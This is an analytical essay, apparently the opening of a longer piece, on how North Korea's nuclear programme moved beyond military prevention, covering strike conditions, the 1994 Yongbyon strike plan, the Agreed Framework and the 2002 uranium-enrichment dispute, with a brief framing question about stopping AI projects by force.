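# How North Korea's nuclear programme passed beyond military prevention, and whether an AI project could do the same

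## What a preventive strike needs in order to succeed

North Korea is one of nine states with nuclear weapons. Around 1980 it began building a reactor suited to making bomb plutonium at Yongbyon, some 100 km north of Pyongyang. In June 1994 the United States had a plan to bomb Yongbyon but did not carry it out. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and in 2017 it flew missiles with the range to reach the United States. Disarming it by force now looks close to unthinkable. This history is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 some writers have proposed that states stop a dangerous AI project by force, or at least threaten to, and anyone considering this has to ask how long the option would stay open.

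### Prevention, preemption and the law

An attack on an unfinished weapons programme is normally a preventive strike, meaning that the attacker wants to stop a rival from gaining a capability later and no attack by the rival is imminent. A preemptive strike is an attempt to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* (Prebeck, 1993), a US Air Force thesis with North Korea as its test case, follows the political scientist Stephen Van Evera in distinguishing the two by each side's incentives. Either side gains by going first when attack is imminent, but when the balance of power is shifting, one side wants war soon and the other wants to delay it. Everyday usage ignores this distinction. In The New York Times' *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012), the attack that Israeli ministers were weighing is described as "pre-emptive", though the dispute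 was about a bomb that Iran had not yet built.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack (Article 51) or with the Security Council's authority. *A more secure world*, a 2004 report by a UN high-level panel, reads long-established law as also letting a state strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. If the threat is more distant, as when a hostile state is acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, the report says a government must take its case to the Council rather than act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

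That is still the mainstream view. Terry Gill, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), argued that Israel's bombings of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007 did not create a new right to stop weapons programmes by force. But O'Meara, in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, regards even the right to act against imminent attacks as unsettled, and the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues, against Gill, that Israel's 2025 strikes responded to an imminent attack. Law seems to have made preventive strikes politically harder without ruling them out.

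### Two routes to a bomb

A bomb needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing it is the hardest step, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), and also the step outsiders have the best chance of seeing.

The plutonium route starts with natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238. Engineers make it into reactor fuel. A reactor that uses graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, so the state needs no enrichment plant. In the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Operators then unload the intensely radioactive spent fuel, dissolve it at a reprocessing plant, and separate out the plutonium chemically. Finally, the plutonium is turned into metal and shaped into a bomb core. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects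 of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), written for the US Congress, gives a rule of thumb that a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. A 30-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time therefore makes about 10 kg a year. International inspectors treat 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb.

Most of the steps in making plutonium happen at large fixed sites. An American satellite photographed the foundations of the Yongbyon reactor in 1980. *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), a history of the programme's early years, describes the reprocessing building that later went up nearby as about two football fields long and six storeys high. It puts the plutonium in one load of the reactor's fuel at about 30 kg, enough for about five warheads. Once the plutonium has been separated, however, the operators can drive it anywhere, and bombing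 the building it came from won't destroy it. Eight kilograms of the metal takes up only about half a litre. Reprocessing plants can also be smaller than the one at Yongbyon. NPEC, a non-proliferation research group, warned in 2004 that small covert plants had become much easier to build than experts had thought 25 years before.

The uranium route to a bomb needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. To enrich uranium, engineers convert it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders throw the heavier molecules outwards, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer gas then passes through a long chain of further centrifuges, called a cascade. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed enormous plants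 and a lot of electricity, whereas a centrifuge plant may use a tenth of the power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* compares a hidden centrifuge plant to any large light-industry building and notes that its owners can put it underground. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A plant sized to fuel one power station could make enough highly enriched uranium for about twenty bombs a year, and starting from stockpiled reactor fuel instead of natural uranium would cut the time needed by more than 65%.

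The Office of Technology Assessment noted that designing and assembling a weapon is much harder to detect than making the fissile material, and a simple fission bomb does not strictly require a nuclear test. An attacker therefore has good targets for some years if a state uses plutonium, but very few after that. If the state enriches uranium with centrifuges instead, the attacker may never know of any targets.

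The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. It requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors account for nuclear material at the sites a state has declared, to detect any diversion to weapons. They have little power to search for undeclared sites, and a member can build up material under inspection and then leave the treaty.

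### The military geography of Korea

The Korean War ended in 1953 with a ceasefire and a buffer strip four kilometres wide, the Demilitarized Zone. The northern neighbourhoods of Seoul, South Korea's capital and largest city, lie 30 km from North Korean territory. North Korea could therefore threaten Seoul with artillery long before it had a nuclear weapon.

Analysts dispute how much damage those guns could do. Casualty estimates run from about 4,500 to over 200,000, according to the Modern War Institute's *Why North Korea's Artillery Threat Should Not Be Exaggerated*. *Lost Seoul?* (2025), by Anderson and Press, gives the most transparent calculation. They found that North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but only two types can reach Seoul, the 170 mm Koksan gun and a 240 mm rocket launcher. They estimate that the North has about 162 of each in working order and within range.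 Their model calculates deaths minute by minute, multiplying the number of surviving guns by their rate of fire and by the deaths each shell causes, as South Korean and American fire destroys the guns and Seoul's residents find shelter.

In the case Anderson and Press consider most plausible, a North Korean attack during a crisis, about 2,600 civilians die in Seoul, more than 2,000 of them almost at once. A surprise attack by unexpectedly competent crews kills about 4,600. If the allies bomb the guns first, the toll falls to between 700 and 1,100. Raising the assumed lethal radius of each shell in a dense city by half doubles the deaths. The model counts only artillery deaths in Seoul and excludes nuclear and chemical weapons.

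These low figures depend on guided rockets and other weapons that South Korea and the United States field today, so they are a poor guide to what a barrage would have done in the 1990s. Leaders at the time also acted on the estimates they had, which were mostly far higher. The lowest figure assumes a large attack on the artillery, with 24 bombers and 120 cruise missiles fired from ships and submarines. An attacker who wanted to hit only the nuclear sites, and to signal that nothing more was coming, would have to leave the artillery alone and so could not count on that figure.

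Other states would not be able to stay out of the conflict. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in the South, under a joint command with South Korean forces, and has had a mutual defence treaty with Seoul since 1953. Retaliation against the South would therefore kill Americans as well as Koreans. China has had a treaty of mutual assistance with the North since 1961, and Russia signed one in 2024. Around 2017, John Mauk, a retired US Army colonel, wrote in War Room, a US Army War College journal, that China's position was to stay neutral as long as the United States did not strike first. On that reading, China might fight if the United States launched a preventive strike.

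### Four conditions for a strike

In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, told The New York Times what he would need to know before attacking Iran. Could Israel do severe damage and cause a major delay? Could the country withstand the counterattack? Did it have support, open or tacit, above all from America? And was this both the last resort and the last opportunity? Adapted to Korea, Barak's practical tests come to four conditions:

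1. The attacker can find the target and hit it.
2. The damage lasts.
3. The retaliation is bearable.
4. The allies who would suffer the retaliation consent.

Finding the targets is hard, even for a dominant air force. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition made Iraq's nuclear facilities one of its twelve main sets of targets, yet UN inspectors kept finding and destroying more of them after the war. Prebeck took this as evidence that precise bombing does not help against sites that planners do not know about.

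A strike can do damage without delaying a programme for long. In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up equipment for an Iraqi reactor while it was still in France, but a year later the Iraqis had repaired the damage. The delay is longer if the strike destroys something slow to replace, such as a reactor, and shorter if the state keeps its engineers, its designs and a stock of spare centrifuges.

In *Closing the Window of Vulnerability* (2019), Ludvík examined every historical attack by one state on another's nuclear installations and found none in which the target had threatened conventional retaliation. In two further cases, where a strike had seemed most likely, he found direct evidence that this threat had deterred the would-be attacker. He concluded that such a threat is enough to prevent a strike. That now looks too strong, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 despite its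 long-standing threats to retaliate. A weaker claim still holds, that the threat deters when the attacker believes it and cannot blunt the retaliation.

Korea differs most from Barak's case on the fourth condition, an ally's consent. Barak wanted the approval of the United States, a stronger ally far from the fighting. In Korea, the United States would carry out the strike, and South Korea would take most of the shelling that followed. American bombers and ships could attack without using Korean bases, so the strike would be physically possible without South Korea's consent. But if the United States struck over Seoul's objection, it would be risking South Korean lives without permission, and minutes later it would need South Korean forces to suppress the North's artillery.

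### A rough decision rule

These conditions come in degrees, and a simple inequality shows how they trade off. Let H be the expected harm if the programme continues, q the share of that harm a strike would remove, r the chance that the strike starts a war, and W the cost of that war. Without a strike the expected loss is H. With one, it is the harm that remains, (1 − q) × H, plus the expected cost of war, r × W. The strike is the better choice only if

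q × H > r × W.

The first two conditions determine q, and the third determines r and W. The fourth concerns who bears W, which the inequality does not show. The nearest official counterpart is the "balance of consequences" test in the United Nations report, which requires that force have a reasonable chance of success and be unlikely to leave things worse than inaction would.

Suppose H is 100,000 expected deaths, for example from a one-in-ten chance of a war that kills a million people. Suppose also that a strike would remove 80% of that harm, and that a war now would kill 500,000.

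| Chance of war (r) | Harm removed (q × H) | Expected cost of war (r × W) | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80,000 | 250,000 | No |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 50,000 | Yes |

The answer changes at r = 0.16. Nobody can estimate the chance of a Korean war that precisely, and two reasonable advisers' estimates could easily fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The same problem applies to W. If r is 0.5, the strike becomes worthwhile once W is below 160,000, which is well within the range of published guesses about the shelling of Seoul alone.

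The rule also assumes that a strike removes the harm, when many strikes only delay it, and the value of a few years' delay depends on how the attacker uses the time. Nor are q and r independent, because a bigger strike may raise q but also raises r by looking more like the start of an invasion. Strictly, r should be the chance of war that the strike adds, since war might come anyway. The rule also compares striking only with doing nothing, although governments can negotiate, impose sanctions, or wait and strike later. Waiting keeps the other options open, but q may fall and W may rise in the meantime.

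### Two ways to pass the point of no return

Here, a programme has passed the point of no return when no available use of force would both stop it and have consequences the attacker would accept. The inequality shows that a programme can reach this point in two ways.

In one, q falls close to zero because a strike can no longer destroy the programme. Its owners have dispersed it, buried it or learned to rebuild it faster than anyone can bomb it. Barak coined the phrase "immunity zone" for this stage in Iran's programme, after which no "surgical means" would bring significant delay. He expected Iran to enter it within about a year. Israel and the United States were still bombing Iranian nuclear sites thirteen years later, so such forecasts deserve some suspicion, though an attack does not by itself prove that the delay was significant.

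In the other case, r × W grows too large, so the attacker could still destroy the programme but could not bear the consequences. This can happen whatever the state of the programme. A government with a single reactor, clearly visible to satellites, may be safe from attack because its guns can reach a city that the attacker has promised to protect. The changes that would make a strike viable again also differ between the two cases. Better intelligence or deeper-penetrating bombs might restore q but would do little to reduce W, while better shelters and faster counter-fire would lower W but do little for q.

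## 1994: the plan to bomb Yongbyon and why it was not carried out

In 1994 almost all of North Korea's nuclear programme that outsiders knew about was at Yongbyon. The reactor, its fuel plant and the reprocessing building were all above ground, and international inspectors had walked through them. The crisis that led the United States to plan an attack on the site had begun in 1992, with a dispute over how much plutonium North Korea had made there.

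### From the first inspections to the unloaded reactor

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. That May it gave the IAEA a 150-page inventory, in which it admitted separating about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990. American intelligence had not known of any reprocessing, according to Leon Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (1997). In July inspectors wiped the surfaces of the glove boxes in which technicians had handled the material. Chemists can date separated plutonium because one of its isotopes slowly decays into americium. The samples pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but they did not show how much plutonium North Korea had extracted. Estimates ran as high as enough for one or two bombs.

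Suspicion centred on 1989, when the operators shut the reactor down for some weeks and could have replaced fuel. William Berry (1995), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, records that American officials disagreed about what happened next. Lawrence Eagleburger, a former secretary of state, told Congress that he believed North Korea already had at least one nuclear weapon. James Woolsey, the new head of the CIA, thought it had enough plutonium for a bomb but had not built one.

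To settle the amount, the IAEA wanted samples from two suspected waste stores at Yongbyon. North Korea said they were military buildings, although American satellite images had shown efforts to bury pipes between one of them and the reprocessing plant. In February 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", which it had carried out only twice before, and set a one-month deadline. On 8 March the United States and South Korea began Team Spirit, a large annual exercise that North Korea called a nuclear war game and that the allies had cancelled the year before. Four days later North Korea became the first state to give the 90 days' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. After talks with American diplomats in New York, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and afterwards claimed a "unique status", partly inside the treaty and partly outside.

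The argument over the next year was about which inspections this status allowed. North Korea would let inspectors check that it was not diverting fuel now. It refused any inspection that might reveal what it had done in the past, information it meant to trade to the Americans as part of a larger bargain. Clinton administration officials came to think that limiting new plutonium mattered more than accounting for the old. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told Sigal that pinning down a few old kilograms while the North accumulated hundreds of new ones would be "technical arms control gone crazy". The IAEA, which had missed Iraq's bomb programme before the Gulf War, did not want to set a precedent by relaxing its rules for North Korea.

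The two concerns came together in the spring of 1994, when the reactor, which held about 7,500 fuel rods, was due for new fuel. Inspectors could later work out whether the operators had replaced fuel in 1989 if they could set aside about 300 of the rods and knew where each had sat in the core. North Korea refused to allow this, and on 12 May it told the IAEA that it had begun unloading. The CIA expected unloading to take three months and the IAEA expected six, but it went so fast that by 2 June Hans Blix, the IAEA's director, reported that the chance to select the rods had gone.

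Inspectors could still watch the rods go into the cooling ponds, so they knew North Korea had not diverted them. But the rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs, and a few months of reprocessing would make it usable. North Korea was also building two larger reactors and a second reprocessing line, which together would have let it make up to 30 more bombs a year.

### The strike plan

That spring William Perry, the American defence secretary, ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional weapons. The fullest public account comes from Ashton Carter, then one of Perry's assistant secretaries. In *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003), his testimony to a Senate committee, he said the planners were very confident that they could destroy the reactor and the rest of the plutonium works, and entomb the plutonium.

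He gave more detail in an interview for FRONTLINE's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003). The planners worked out where a precision weapon would have to land to bring down each building at the site, including the reactor, the fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and the reactors under construction. They could have used tactical aircraft, strategic bombers, cruise missiles or some combination. *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war*, a 2017 Los Angeles Times interview, mentions cruise missiles and F-117 stealth fighters.

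The planners' main technical worry was radioactivity. The Yongbyon reactor is much smaller than the one that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, but like that reactor it contains graphite, which can burn. A fire in the core could have carried fission products downwind. Perry and Ashton Carter both said they were confident that a strike could avoid this, and Carter said he was confident even if the reactor was running. Neither explained publicly how, so the claim is hard to check.

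By June North Korea had moved the fuel from the reactor core into storage ponds, so an attack on the plutonium would have had to bury the ponds. On 15 June Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter, both former officials of the previous administration, publicly proposed an ultimatum that North Korea accept continuous inspection or the United States would remove its capacity to reprocess the fuel. They acknowledged that bombing the reprocessing plant and the ponds could start a second Korean war.

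Entombing the plutonium would not have destroyed it. The North Koreans could in principle have dug for the rods, though only through highly radioactive rubble and in view of American satellites. Losing the reprocessing plant would probably have hurt the programme more, because North Korea could not make a bomb from the rods without it. Ashton Carter expected the strike to set the programme back "many years". That seems plausible, since North Korea had needed about six years to build its one small reactor and would have had to rebuild in full view.

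The estimate did not cover the plutonium that North Korea had separated before 1992. Nobody outside the country knew where it was, as Carter told the senators, and no expert doubted that it could yield a bomb or perhaps two. Even a perfect strike on Yongbyon could therefore have prevented only a large arsenal, not a very small one. Except for this missing plutonium, the plan did well on the first two conditions for a strike: the attacker can hit the target, and the damage lasts.

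### The war the planners expected

Nobody in the Pentagon thought the fighting would be confined to Yongbyon. North Korea had about a million troops near the Demilitarized Zone, thousands of guns aimed at Seoul, and Scud missiles that could reach much of the South. The United States and South Korea had a joint plan for defeating an invasion, Operations Plan 5027, and Ashton Carter was sure they would destroy the North's forces within a few weeks and its government soon after. But much of the fighting would take place in Seoul's crowded suburbs, and he told FRONTLINE that officials had expected "many, many tens of thousands of deaths". Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002) reported a newspaper article from the same year in which he and Perry recalled preparing to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably have followed a strike.

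The best-known estimate is higher, at 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days. It comes from *The Two Koreas* (1997), a history by Don Oberdorfer, a former Washington Post correspondent. By his account, Perry and the senior commanders gave President Clinton the figures on 19 May 1994, a day after a Pentagon conference on how to fight a war in Korea.

The briefers estimated these numbers for a full-scale war, however it began, although people now often quote them as the consequences of bombing Yongbyon. The numbers do not measure how likely a strike was to cause such a war. "Casualties" included the wounded as well as the dead, but not civilians or North Koreans, of whom the briefers said only that an enormous number would die. The calculation behind the figures does not seem to be public, so we cannot tell what the briefers assumed about, for example,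 the accuracy of the North's artillery or how long American reinforcements would take to arrive.

Oberdorfer also reported an estimate by General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, that a full-scale war might kill a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans.

The result of the decision rule q × H > r × W depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. Suppose the chance that a strike starts a war, r, is one half. If "many tens of thousands" of deaths means 50,000, the expected death toll from the strike is 25,000. With Luck's estimate of a million, it is 500,000. A president who believed the lower estimate could reasonably have ordered the strike to stop a large North Korean arsenal, while one who believed the higher estimate would have had to expect a catastrophe from inaction to justify it.

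Anderson and Press's estimate for Seoul doesn't settle which was closer, because it assumes today's counter-fire against the North's artillery. In June 1994 Perry told the Senate that the North had an "overwhelming advantage" in numbers of guns (Department of Defense, 1994).

The men who had drawn up the plan disagreed about how North Korea would respond to a strike. Perry believed that it would retaliate against the South and that the fighting could spread through the region. Ashton Carter thought the United States might deter retaliation by warning the North's leaders beforehand that they could lash out after the strike, but that doing so would end their regime. He conceded that nobody could promise the president that the warning would work, but he still thought the risk worth taking, given what a nuclear North Korea might do or sell.

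### The White House meeting and the call from Pyongyang

In public, the administration was pursuing sanctions. After Blix's report, it began drafting a UN resolution that would impose penalties in stages. North Korea had repeatedly said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, and on 13 June it announced that it would no longer allow even the limited inspections. China opposed sanctions, and Japan and South Korea were reluctant to impose any without Security Council approval.

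The Pentagon wanted more forces in Korea before sanctions took effect, in case the sanctions provoked an attack. But sending reinforcements could also provoke one. The United States had spent months assembling an army next to Iraq in 1990 and 1991 before it attacked, and in 1994 North Korean officers warned the Americans that Korea would not be like Iraq: "We will not give you time to collect troops around Korea" (document published by the National Security Archive, 2013). In Seoul, the stock market plunged and shoppers emptied store shelves.

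Clinton and his senior advisers met at the White House on 16 June. Oberdorfer describes three options for reinforcing the 37,000 American troops then in the South:

- about 2,000 support troops, who would prepare the way for larger forces, with extra radars for locating North Korean guns;
- more than 10,000 troops, with additional combat aircraft and a second aircraft carrier group;
- tens of thousands of soldiers and marines, and still more air power.

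Perry and the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred the middle option, which included F-117s. These aircraft also appear in accounts of the strike plan, so North Korean officers watching them arrive would have had trouble telling whether they were a precaution or the first stage of an attack.

Sigal writes that Clinton decided that day to send substantial reinforcements, but Oberdorfer writes that Clinton had not yet chosen among the options when a telephone call from Jimmy Carter in Pyongyang interrupted the meeting.

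Former president Jimmy Carter had held an invitation to North Korea for years. In early June he asked Clinton to support a visit, and *Carters Visit to the DPRK* (2008) describes Clinton as agreeing reluctantly. Refusing was also risky, because Clinton might later appear to have thrown away a chance to avoid war. Press guidance from 14 June described the trip as unofficial and on Carter's own initiative. Gallucci had briefed Carter but gave him no negotiating instructions.

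In Pyongyang, Carter met Kim Il Sung, who had ruled North Korea since its foundation. Kim promised to freeze the nuclear programme, let the inspectors stay, and discuss dismantling the reactors and the reprocessing plant in talks with the United States. Carter also spoke out against sanctions, and they lost what support they had in the Security Council.

The White House was wary, and that afternoon Clinton told reporters only that the North Koreans "may have offered new steps" (Clinton, 1994, *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea*). His administration then made the terms more exact. Clinton later explained to reporters that it would suspend the push for sanctions only in return for a verifiable freeze, with no refuelling of the reactor and no reprocessing during the talks (Clinton, 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). North Korea accepted on 22 June.

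Jimmy Carter had by then declared the crisis over. *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* (Fisher 1994), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, objected that the programme was still the most serious threat to peace in Asia. The immediate danger of war had receded, but North Korea still had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the unloaded fuel.

### What the Agreed Framework froze and what it left out

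Kim Il Sung died on 8 July, the day the new talks began. They resumed under his son, Kim Jong Il, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor, stop work on two larger reactors, leave the reprocessing plant idle and let inspectors verify all this on site. In later phases it would dismantle all these facilities.

In return, the United States promised to help supply two light-water reactors, ship oil until they were working, and build diplomatic and economic ties. It also gave security assurances. Light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but they are harder to use for weapons, and North Korea would have had to import the enriched fuel they run on. South Korea's share of the cost was about $3 billion.

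The agreement postponed the dispute that had started the crisis. North Korea would have to account for its past plutonium before the new reactors were complete, but not immediately. Gallucci and the Pentagon had always wanted to deal with future production before past production.

Ashton Carter thought the freeze was very valuable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty alone would have let North Korea keep separating plutonium as long as it reported the amounts, as Japan does, so simply returning to the treaty would have meant what he called an inspected bomb programme. During the eight years of the freeze, North Korea separated none of the plutonium in the unloaded rods and produced no more. Carter estimated that without the freeze, the country could have had enough plutonium for about fifty bombs by 2003.

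He was equally clear about the agreement's limits. It never reached the phase in which North Korea would hand over its older plutonium. Inspectors had no regular access to the rest of the country, where the North could hide a weapons laboratory or an enrichment plant. The agreement also did not cover ballistic missiles.

The rods also stayed in North Korea. American specialists helped to store them, but throughout the freeze North Korea was only a few months from having the plutonium. Anyone still considering a strike at least knew where the fuel was until the agreement collapsed in 2002. The freeze delayed the programme for years, which was the aim of the strike, and did so without a war. But it left the buildings standing, and North Korea could end it whenever it chose.

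### Was a strike ever close?

The evidence suggests that the United States did not come within hours of bombing Yongbyon, although popular accounts tend to say it did. In April 1994 Perry flew to Seoul and told Rhee Byong Tae, South Korea's defence minister, "We will not initiate war", according to a cable published by the National Security Archive (2014). He added that the allies should not invite a war by being weak.

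The Pentagon's papers for May and June, now partly declassified, contain agendas and briefing notes for a series of top-level meetings on inspections, sanctions, military readiness and the next round of talks. The legible text does not mention a strike. This is weak evidence, because the censors removed a great deal and would have removed any mention of a strike. But it agrees with the Los Angeles Times interview, according to which Perry himself decided not to go ahead with the plan.

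On 16 June, Clinton faced a choice about sanctions and reinforcements, either of which could have led to war. North Korea might have struck first to stop the build-up, and Perry later told North Korean officials that his greatest fear had been a war by miscalculation. Such a war could have broken out without anyone in Washington deciding to launch a preventive strike. The question of whether to strike would have become much more pressing if North Korea had started to reprocess the rods, but because of the freeze, Clinton never had to decide.

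### Three explanations for the outcome

Kim Young-sam, then South Korea's president, wrote in his memoir that he persuaded Clinton to call off the airstrikes at the last moment. According to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), which retells his account, Kim learned of the plan in June, summoned the American ambassador, James Laney, and pleaded with him to stop it. He then protested to Clinton that a war would kill countless people and collapse the economy, and that by allowing one he "would be committing a sin before history and the Korean people".

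Kim's government certainly dreaded a war. In April Rhee had told Perry that another one would be a hundred times worse than the last and that the country would be "totally wiped out". It is much less clear whether Kim's protest changed anything. He and Clinton spoke about North Korea on 3 June, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994), but that call is missing from a set of their conversations released by the Clinton Presidential Library (1994). Neither man mentions a strike in the record of their call on 22 June. There was also no order for Kim to reverse if Perry had already set the plan aside.

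The same records show that Kim, who opposed going to war, also distrusted the deal that made war unnecessary. In August he told Clinton that nobody could rely on any commitment the North made. In October, with the agreement nearly ready, he called the public reaction in South Korea the most critical crisis of his presidency and said that he would not trust North Korea even if it signed. His position was awkward but probably common in Seoul.

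Kim had taken credit for preventing the strike, but by 2008 he had changed his mind. According to a leaked American cable from that year, he told a US diplomat privately that a military strike would have left everyone better off if it had made the peninsula "nuclear-free". His remark is limited evidence of what would have happened, because he knew by then that North Korea had tested a bomb, and he was comparing that outcome with the best possible result of a strike. The strike might have started the war he had feared, and it could not have reached the plutonium hidden elsewhere.

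A simpler explanation is the harm expected from North Korean retaliation. Perry is the best witness for this, since he both commissioned the plan and decided against it, and he has consistently given the likely retaliation as his reason. But the expected harm does not fully explain the decision, because Ashton Carter knew the same estimates and was willing to accept the risk. This explanation is also hard to separate from South Korea's objections. Most of the people who would have died were South Koreans, and Perry said that the United States had to care about them as much as about its own citizens. If the American defence secretary was already taking their deaths into account, Seoul did not need to veto the strike at the last moment. The 38 North article's much larger claim, that South Korean reluctance explains North Korea's eventual success, depends on what happened over the following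 decades.

Jimmy Carter's mission best explains the timing. In *Carter leaves complex legacy on Korean Peninsula*, Young Gyo Kim (2025) reports that Thomas Hubbard, a State Department official during the crisis, told Voice of America that the visit had significantly lowered tensions. Without it, the administration would very likely have gone ahead with reinforcements and continued to pursue sanctions that week. Perry had already rejected the strike for other reasons, but the mission may be why he never had to reconsider.

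### Sigal's case against threats

Sigal thinks the debate about force starts too late, because American pressure had helped create the emergency that the strike was supposed to solve. In September 1991 the United States announced that it would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, including those in South Korea, and it later cancelled Team Spirit for 1992. North Korea responded by agreeing with the South to forgo nuclear weapons and reprocessing, and by accepting inspectors. In the spring of 1992 it even offered to abandon reprocessing in exchange for help with light-water reactors, but the United States did not reply. That offer was close to the bargain the two sides struck in 1994.

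Instead, Sigal argues, the United States took a "crime-and-punishment" approach, demanding that North Korea first answer for its past and offering little except further talks. North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty when Team Spirit resumed, and when Washington made further talks depend on satisfying the IAEA about the fuel rods, it unloaded them anyway. Sigal also argues that North Korea hardly behaved like a government racing for a bomb. It could have removed the fuel and extracted the plutonium at any time from 1992, but it waited until May 1994 to unload the fuel and then did not reprocess it.

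The sequence of events supports Sigal fairly well, but the North's motive is harder to establish. Ashton Carter saw the same delay at the time and thought the North was playing for time. Kim Il Sung made his offer to Jimmy Carter when sanctions and American reinforcements both seemed to be on their way, so the threat may have helped produce the deal that Sigal credits to cooperation. Sigal was also writing in 1997. Five years later, Washington confronted North Korea over a secret enrichment programme, which makes it harder to believe that the North had simply been offering to trade away its whole programme.

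A narrower version of his argument seems right, namely that pressure over the smaller quantity of old plutonium made the larger quantity of new plutonium a more urgent problem. The threats recovered none of the old plutonium. By the end of the dispute, five or six bombs' worth of new plutonium was in the cooling ponds, several steps closer to a weapon than when it had been inside a working reactor.

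Perry's judgement implies that the programme had already passed the point of no return, at least for the time being, since he saw no way to bomb Yongbyon with consequences he would accept, while Ashton Carter's implies that it had not. Neither doubted that American aircraft could destroy the site. The obstacles were the third condition, bearable retaliation, and the fourth, the consent of the ally who would suffer it. North Korea was protected by its conventional army and Seoul's position near the border, at a time when it had two nuclear weapons at most and quite possibly none.

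## 2002 to 2009: the plutonium leaves the known site and the first bombs are tested

The Agreed Framework kept Yongbyon frozen for eight years, but by 2002 neither government was happy with it. The promised light-water reactors were far behind schedule, and North Korea still had not accounted for its old plutonium. President George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, had called North Korea, Iraq and Iran part of an "axis of evil". The agreement then collapsed within about three months in a dispute over uranium.

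### The enrichment accusation

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack 2003) describes what followed in detail. In early October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, flew to Pyongyang and told officials that relations could not improve until North Korea dismantled the programme. He showed them no evidence. Kim Gye Gwan, a vice foreign minister, called the charge a fabrication. North Korea's leaders conferred overnight, and the next day Kim's superior, Kang Sok Ju, gave an answer that the two sides have described differently ever since.

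Kelly believed Kang had admitted the programme existed and declared the Agreed Framework void. According to North Korea, Kang said only that his country was "entitled" to nuclear weapons, and to more powerful ones, and would neither confirm nor deny the details. Later that month the North's foreign ministry offered to settle the matter if the United States recognised its sovereignty, signed a non-aggression treaty and did not obstruct its economy. The Bush administration refused to negotiate because it thought talks would reward cheating.

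In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Harrison (2005), in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, argued that the known purchases did not support this claim. One bomb of the simplest design needs about 60 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would take 1,300 good centrifuges three years to make. A plant of that size needs hundreds of frequency converters to control the motors, but North Korea had tried to buy only two in 1999 and three in 2003. It had also ordered 200 tons of aluminium tubes, but European and Egyptian authorities stopped the first 22 tons, and nobody had shown that any of the rest arrived. Harrison thought the North might have been aiming only at low-enriched reactor fuel, or might have had no coherent programme.

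He conceded that even this would have broken the rules, because the Agreed Framework reaffirmed an earlier agreement between the two Koreas that banned enrichment plants of any kind. But he thought a technical violation was a poor reason to give up the freeze on plutonium.

The administration's statements became more cautious. Harrison pointed out in *Crafting Intelligence* (2005) that when he challenged the administration to produce its evidence, the State Department's reply mentioned a uranium programme but not a military one. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007), the CIA wrote in November 2002 that North Korea was "constructing" a plant. In later reports it wrote that the North had the "goal" of constructing one, and a similar assessment for 2003 did not mention the programme. But the article also quotes a former State Department official who believed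 the North had probably imported parts for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges.

In 2002 there was good public evidence that North Korea was trying to buy enrichment equipment, but only weak evidence that it had an enrichment plant. North Korea showed visitors a working plant in 2010, so Harrison was too doubtful about what its engineers could eventually do, although that does not prove the CIA was right about what they had built by 2002. Either way, the enrichment programme was then years from producing a bomb, while the rods at Yongbyon already contained enough plutonium for five or six.

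### The end of the freeze

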